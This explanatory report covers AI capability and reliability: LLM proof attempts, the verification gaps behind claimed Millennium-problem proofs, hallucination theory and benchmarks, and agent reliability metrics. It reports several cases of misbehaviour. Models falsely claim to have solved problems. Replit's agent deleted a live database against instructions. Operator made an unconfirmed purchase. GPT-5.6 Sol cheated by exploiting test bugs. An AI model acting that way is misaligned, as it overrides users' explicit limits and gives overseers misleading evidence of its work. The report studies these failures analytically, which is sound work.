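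Faulty logic was the most common error. In one solution, Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single case and then used it for all cases. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". Several models generalized from a pattern in small numbers without proving that it always held, a method that can produce the right number on the AIME but not a valid proof.

Models boxed final answers even when the problem asked for a proof. Petrov and colleagues attributed this to reinforcement learning, which often rewards a final answer that the model has put in a box. One model, QwQ, correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied the condition in problem 5, but boxed only the number 2.

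Students usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed they had. They were also poor judges of each other's work. Even with the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 gave some models about 20 times as many points as the human judges had. o4-mini came closer overall, but it gave o1-pro 12.8 points, compared with 1.2 from the human judges.

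### Gold medals and a benchmark that ran out

In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 35 of 42 points. The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's solutions independently.

These were experimental systems working on different problems, so the rise from 12.6 to 35 points doesn't measure the progress of any one model. But in both cases people marked complete proofs of new problems. Petrov and colleagues wrote in the first half of 2025 that LLMs were "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning", and this was out of date within months.

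The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of harder problems that it mostly keeps private. In July 2025, when Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems.

In June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But faulty problems can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved the rest would have scored 58%.

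FrontierMath, like the AIME, scores only final answers. Petrov and colleagues point out that this does not capture the full complexity of mathematical reasoning. Astra's score is strong evidence that it can find answers to very hard questions, but weaker evidence that it could prove each answer.

### Open problems and the success rate

The unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat surface. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 give four such pairs. Pushing the square over until one diagonal also has length 1 gives five. For large n, Erdős found that a carefully chosen grid gives slightly more pairs than any fixed multiple of n. The open question was whether some other arrangement could do substantially better.

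An OpenAI model solved the problem in May 2026, and mathematicians outside the company checked the proof. One valid proof of a result nobody had proved before is enough to show that the model can produce such proofs.

However, the result must be new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as "open", explained that the label meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had been useful as a search tool, but the episode was not evidence that it could do original mathematics.

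Readers also can't tell from a success how many attempts failed. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run, AI solved 2 of 68 open problems within a fixed budget. The two solutions show capability despite the 66 failures, but a mathematician who gave the same system another problem of this kind should expect a roughly 97% chance of failure. With so few problems, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

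This is still impressive by ordinary standards, since experts had not solved these problems either. The fixed budget makes the rate meaningful, because a company that could keep spending until something worked might report the same two successes after far more attempts. The rate doesn't show what the system does when it fails, which also matters to users. If it writes a convincing false proof instead of admitting that it has none, it can waste a week of a mathematician's time as well as the computing time.

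### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to fluids. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure divided by its density, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

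On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, allow a fluid's speed to grow without limit in a finite time. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards, shrinking and speeding up. The Next Web suspected in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* that the outside force might put the result beyond the prize's terms, partly because OpenAI said it would not claim the money. But the official problem has four versions, and the two that OpenAI says it settled allow a smooth force.

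OpenAI used an unreleased model and first tried all the open Millennium problems. After its agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and passed useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Anyone can run this check. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the theorem stated in it, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains, so people still have to check that it is the theorem they wanted.

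A successful check may also fail to cover the paper published with the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The statement is true, but the proof relied on the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra used the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the proof that Lean correctly accepted was not the one Astra had been given.

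They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. At one step, the paper requires m + 4 derivatives of the input to control a solution's first m derivatives, while the Lean code uses m + 5. The code therefore proves a weaker result at that step, by a somewhat different method. This doesn't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

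The theorem has strong support, but the written argument still needs ordinary peer review. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the proof was "not written for humans".

The same gap between checking and understanding has appeared in later claims. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, after confirming that about a million lines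 of Lean code addressed the right problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The same day he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Specialists have certified the Riemann proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. But nobody outside the team had checked the new Navier–Stokes claim, and the team had yet to release a numerical certificate it depends on.

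### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. They included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in computer science. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

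A day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations among the reasons.

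Experts had read few of the 722 manuscripts when three were withdrawn, so the 0.4% withdrawal rate is not a reliable estimate of the error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered seven relevant, and only one of them had a formal check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

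Outsiders also can't work out how often the model succeeds. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives 9%, but that isn't a reliable success rate, because a family can contain several results, OpenAI may have left out correct solutions that it found uninteresting, and some of the published results may be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well, which would let other researchers see which kinds of problem it can't handle.

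The release shows that results no longer require an effort on the scale of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that most followed one fixed procedure. A specialist may need weeks to check a proof that has no Lean version, even though finding it may now take only a few hours of computing.

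### Why mathematics is favourable ground

Repeated attempts help when someone can recognise a correct answer, and in mathematics a program can often do this. If a model proves a theorem in only 3% of independent attempts, 100 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one valid proof, and a perfect checker would find it without anyone having to read the failures. In practice the attempts are not independent. Petrov and colleagues saw models try the same wrong strategy repeatedly, which is presumably one reason OpenAI encouraged its groups of agents to explore different approaches to Navier–Stokes.

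The benefit shrinks quickly if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every valid proof but also 5% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it would accept about 30 valid proofs and 49 invalid ones, so most of the accepted proofs would be wrong. LLMs that mark proofs as generously as o3-mini did would do even worse. The manuscripts without Lean proofs therefore deserve much less trust than the others, even though the same model wrote them.

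Automatic checking also supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning, and their effect depends heavily on what the program checks. Rewarding only the final number can encourage habits like QwQ's boxed 2, whereas a Lean check rewards the whole argument. Few other subjects allow such thorough automatic checking. A compiler and a set of tests can partly check software, but no program can verify a doctor's diagnosis or determine whether a judge will accept a lawyer's argument.

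### Research without a proof checker

AI research is a useful comparison because it involves a lot of programming but has no equivalent of Lean to check the finished paper. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

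Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research, and the original authors may have favoured their own approach to the question. Still, the results are consistent with a difference between mathematics and open-ended research. Someone trying to prove a theorem knows in advance what counts as success. A researcher with an open-ended question also has to decide which experiment would answer it, whether the evidence is strong enough and what follows from it. These decisions can be poor even when the code runs perfectly.

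Running the agents more often would not solve this problem the way it can for proofs. If the agents produced 100 papers and three were good, someone with the original authors' expertise would have to read all 100 to find the good ones.

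## Why models state falsehoods, and how often

No program checks a date of birth as a model writes it, the way a program can check a proof. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper attributes such errors to pre-training, which produces them even when the training text contains none, and to the tests developers use to compare models, which reward guessing more than admitting ignorance.

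### From recognising a true statement to producing one

The first explanation starts from an easier task, in which a program decides whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements come from the training text, which the researchers assume is free of errors, and half are plausible falsehoods chosen at random. Any language model can do this task because it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and as invalid otherwise.

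A model that does badly on this test must also produce falsehoods when it writes. If it accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. Rejecting true statements also leads to falsehoods, but less directly. Suppose the true statements that a model rejects make up 10% of real text. If the model is well trained, about 10% of its own output will also be statements below that threshold. The true ones among them are too few and too improbable to fill that 10%, so most of it must be false.

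Adding the two effects together gives

error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the validity test) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements. For a question about someone's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is only about half a percentage point. If a model misjudged 10% of the statements on the validity test and δ were zero, at least 19.5% of its own answers would be false.

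The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration: the difference between the share of real text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, because any difference means that scaling the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

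### Facts that appear once

The size of the error depends on whether the true statements follow a pattern. Models rarely misspell words, because correct spelling follows one. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only by reading it somewhere. Einstein's appears in many documents, while another person's may appear in a single obituary.

Suppose a training text states birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those statements are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. Alan Turing devised a way to use such single mentions to estimate how much a sample has missed. By this method, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A calibrated base model will state birthdays for such people about as often as real text does, and almost all of those dates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the model to get at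 least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The number of birthdays mentioned only once mainly indicates how many other birthdays a network never saw. The network may well have memorised some of the 200 that were mentioned once.

The theorem subtracts an allowance for chance, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, the allowance is about 12 percentage points, which would reduce the guaranteed 20% to about 8%. With 100 million, it is about 1.5 points. The researchers also show that some calibrated model can have an error rate of roughly the share of single mentions, so the guaranteed minimum cannot be much higher than that share.

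Some other errors come from how text is split into tokens. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials. The network receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters are not separate inputs. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one D. A chain of thought can correct this kind of mistake because the question contains everything needed to answer it, but it can't supply a birthday that the model was never given.

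### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that guesses a birthday at random will be right once in 365 times, so on average it scores slightly better than a model that says "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, a rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

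The researchers propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Correct answers still earn one point and abstentions earn none. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). A guess at 60% confidence would then score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence it would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

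Some exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the main benchmarks, including programming tests, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test when customers look at other scores. They also want the instructions to state the threshold. A tester could then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model answers fewer of them, and gets fewer wrong, as the penalty rises.

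The argument about grading is convincing but limited. It proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, which is almost obvious, but it doesn't show how much of a particular model's hallucination comes from developers pursuing high scores. Human raters who prefer a confident tone could also cause hallucination.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proved an earlier version of the result about single mentions. Other researchers and journalists have since argued that hallucination is inevitable in general.

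The 2025 paper rejects that conclusion with a counterexample. A program could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate. The theorem still holds, because this program's output looks nothing like real text, so its δ is large. The theorem rules out only a model that both imitates the distribution of its training text and makes no errors. A base model has to imitate that distribution because pre-training rewards doing so, but a finished chatbot does not.

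In the theorem, "calibrated" means that the model's output matches real text in the way that δ measures. In everyday use, a well-calibrated adviser who claims to be 80% sure is right about 80% of the time. A chatbot could be well calibrated in the everyday sense, abstaining whenever it is unsure, and still have a large δ.

Computational difficulty doesn't make errors inevitable either, because a model can abstain. For example, no practical program can decipher a message encrypted with a strong code, so a model that has to give the plain text will usually be wrong. It can avoid the error if "I don't know" counts as a valid answer.

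Abstaining helps less with the limit identified by a third group of proofs, from 2024 and 2025. They show that for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that abstains fails in the second way. The program with the database and calculator never errs, but it can answer so few questions that few people would pay for it.

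Some proofs also depend on an unusual definition of hallucination. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical study, notes that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a statement counts as a fact only if it belongs to the collection from which the training text was drawn. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia lacks, even something true, such as a correct proof of an open problem.

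Liu and colleagues, who built the HalluWorld benchmark, define hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that shows in a model's output. To apply this definition, a tester must specify which world the output should match, such as an encyclopedia, a contract or the state of a game, and which source takes priority when two conflict. This helps explain why tests disagree. If a contract gives the wrong date for a meeting and a model repeats it, the answer is correct in a test of summaries but wrong in a test of facts. The definition is less useful for explaining why models make errors. A model could accurately represent that it lacks a person's birthday and still guess, because its training rewarded guessing.

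### What the strongest models score

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test that penalises wrong answers. The first version, *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. An LLM wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the scheme of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5 and a penalty of one point.

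Scores have risen quickly. When the test appeared in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. Within days Gemini 3 Pro reached 13, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led with 44 on the same test. In October Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

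The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. It measures how often a model that lacked the answer gave a wrong one instead of holding back. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports a rate of 81% for GPT-5, but that model answered 39% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 49% of all the questions (81% of the remaining 61%).

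With this definition, the published figures are enough to work out approximately what each model did. The first two rows of the table use the new questions and the others use the old ones:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
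| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |

Fable answered more questions correctly than any other model on the new version, yet it gave wrong answers more than four times as often as Carbon. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about 69%, compared with 11% for Carbon. In April, Artificial Analysis had found the same combination in GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy of any model but only the third-highest net score. A company can improve a model's accuracy without reducing how often it guesses, or the reverse.

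Which model is better depends on how much harm a mistake does. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three points instead of one, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model might abstain more often if its instructions mentioned the higher penalty. Someone who can quickly check each answer may still prefer Fable, because it gives the right answer more often. A hospital that acted on answers about drug doses without checking them would have good reason to prefer Carbon.

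A low hallucination rate is not enough either, because a model can achieve one by declining almost every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest in November, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, which means it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

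Other scores penalize guessing less. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) corrected wrong answers and removed duplicates in an OpenAI test to produce a set of 1,000 short factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at the time, with an F1 score of 55.6. F1 combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. At that score, a guess raises the expected F1 if its chance of being right is above about 28%, half the score. A developer who wanted a high F1 would therefore train a model to answer many questions that it would probably get wrong.

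Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that abstention now has some weight in a general ranking. The company's main index combines nine tests and bases 10% of the total on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% on a low hallucination rate on that test. For a model that answers 60% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and declines the rest, one more guess would raise its index only if the chance of being right were above about 56%. The index also includes a version of Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks on which Kalai and colleagues found no credit for abstaining.

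These figures don't show how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use, because the tests are deliberately difficult. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, started with questions that had interested many users and had answers in Wikipedia, then kept only those that were still hard for models. Users who ask easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, will see far fewer errors than such a test suggests. The models tested on AA-Omniscience also had no tools, while many users have chatbots connected to a search engine.

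### What documents can and cannot fix

The usual remedy for missing knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The model can then give a birthday recorded in only one obituary, if the search finds it.

*HalluHard* (2026) tested how much web search helps in longer conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. It contains 950 opening questions with follow-ups, so a mistake in one answer can affect the next. A claim counted as a hallucination if its reference was faulty or the source did not support it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and still in more than 30% with it. That model dates from November 2025, and its successors may hallucinate less.

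Retrieval can fail at several points. The search may miss the right document, leaving the model to abstain or guess, as it would without retrieval. Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing. A document the search does find may be wrong or out of date, and a faithful summary will repeat the error. The model may also misread a correct passage or cite a source for a claim it doesn't make. Suppose a search finds the right passage 90% of the time and the model reports it correctly 95% of the time. About 86% of answers will then be right and supported by a document. For the 10% of questions where the search fails, the developer's training of the model to handle uncertainty mostly determines whether it states a falsehood or says it couldn't find the answer.

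An answer with links can also look better supported than it is. A reader who sees a link after a sentence may assume that the linked page confirms it, and can only check by opening the page. Lawyers have had the same problem with legal research tools.

### News answers from four assistants

Retrieval is difficult for news because the facts change after training ends and a model has to distinguish today's report from last month's. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a study of this in October 2025, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public-service media organisations in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated fact from opinion.

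The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, were the most common and affected 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, far more than the other three assistants, largely because of poor sourcing.

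The 45% counts answers with any significant problem, though people often quote it as the rate of false answers. If 20% of answers had major inaccuracies, at least 25% had only other significant problems. The raters also worked for news organisations, which have an interest in how assistants credit their reporting, so they may have judged missing attributions more strictly than ordinary readers would. This matters less for the accuracy figure, because an answer that names the wrong office-holder is no use to a reader, whoever rates it.

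The assistants date from mid-2025, and several generations of models have since replaced them. Gemini's results are a particularly poor guide to the present, because Google's newest models rarely guess on AA-Omniscience. However, that test covers fixed facts and involves no searching, so it can't show whether a current assistant would notice that an article is out of date or attribute a quotation to the right newspaper. Sourcing errors also make other errors harder to find, because a reader checking a doubtful claim has to start from the source the assistant names.

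## AI agents that are capable but not reliable

An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools, such as running code, browsing the web or issuing a refund. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on its mistakes, for example by booking a flight for the wrong date. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two failures from 2025. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking its user to confirm it. Both agents had seemed capable in internal tests.

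### How the success bar changes the time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

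chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length h has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures difficulty, not working time, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes. This means the model is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. On METR's original tasks, its horizon at 80% success was only 27 minutes, less than a tenth as long.

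If Opus had been equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. Its actual horizon was much shorter, which suggests that tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. METR found this directly with GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

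Extending the curve for Opus gives a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% success and 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is too unreliable to take seriously, and METR doesn't publish horizons at that level. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If one task in a hundred had a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

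The gap between the 50% and 80% success thresholds looks smaller when measured by how long models would take to close it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calculates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and METR says the 50% horizon follows a very similar trend. At that pace, the 80% horizon would reach the level of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon about 14 months later.

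### What the newest horizons leave uncertain

METR (2026) has since moved to a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. But this set also soon became too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

In June, METR (2026) found another problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a bug in the test instead of solving the task. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Cheating may produce a high score, but a customer can learn little from that score about whether the agent would do the job as asked.

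METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving quickly at some tasks but were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

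Even a precise time horizon would be hard to apply to office work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose solutions a program can check. The people it times also know less about the project than an employee would, so a task rated at two hours might take an employee less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole.

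Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than METR's figures. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a forecast of which jobs agents can take over, but it isn't evidence that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

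### Measuring more than the success rate

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One always fails at spreadsheets, while the other fails at a different fifth of the work each day. An employer could avoid giving the first agent spreadsheets but would have to check everything the second one did. Rabanser and colleagues therefore tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy, using four dimensions borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

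The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. From GAIA, they used 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. From τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, they used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because an earlier study had found errors in the rest.

*Consistency* is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. Each agent tried every task five times, and the score for a task was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successes. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computation each time.

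To measure *robustness*, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time or changed the format of the data. They divided the agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy.

*Predictability* measures how closely the confidence an agent states after each task matches the result. The researchers squared the difference between this confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), averaged the squares across tasks, and subtracted that average from 1. If an agent is 90% confident, the squared difference is 0.81 when it failed and 0.01 when it succeeded.

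*Safety* combines how often an agent breaks rules, for example by refunding the wrong amount, with how serious the violations are. The overall score averages the other three dimensions. It leaves safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster.

In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the worst agent to 80.0% for the best, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over 24 months of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

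Those ranges exaggerate the contrast because the scales are different. An agent that always fails, and predicts that it will, would get perfect scores for predictability and for reaching the same result every time, so even a weak agent can have a fairly high reliability score. Comparing how far each score is from perfect is fairer. The most accurate agent fails about a quarter as often as the least accurate one (20% against 83%), while the most reliable agent's shortfall is about two-fifths of the least reliable one's (0.13 against 0.31). By this measure, accuracy still varies more than reliability.

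Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their blog post *New Paper* that reliability could be improving quickly even though it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If it kept rising at a constant rate, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The dimensions also improved unevenly. Recent models break fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds are still their most common violation. Most agents handle tool failures well, but some do noticeably worse when a user rephrases a request. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways.

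Newer models also estimate their overall success rate better, but on GAIA they have not become better at identifying which tasks they got wrong. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check.

These findings come from two benchmarks, with one agent program for each. An LLM judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Agents could find GAIA's answers online until the researchers blocked the known copies. The researchers argue that their metrics could have given early warning of the Replit and Operator failures, but that is a judgement in hindsight, because they tested models rather than those products.

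METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, seems to contradict this. It attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the word "reliability". METR counts an agent as more reliable if it completes more of its attempts, while Rabanser and colleagues would count most of that gain as accuracy.

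### Retrying and unattended work

For the model that was right in seven of ten runs, it mattered whether the user needed one correct answer or three in a row. Over ten tries the difference is much larger:

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | 10 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0 |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
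| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, so the middle column is the relevant one. With a 30% chance per try, ten tries give a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰), and the attacker can usually tell which try worked. A company that leaves an agent to run its payroll needs every step to be right, as in the last column, and its jobs may take far more than ten steps. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, a 100-step job will have no mistakes only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish 99% of such jobs without a mistake, the agent would have to get about 99.99% of steps right.

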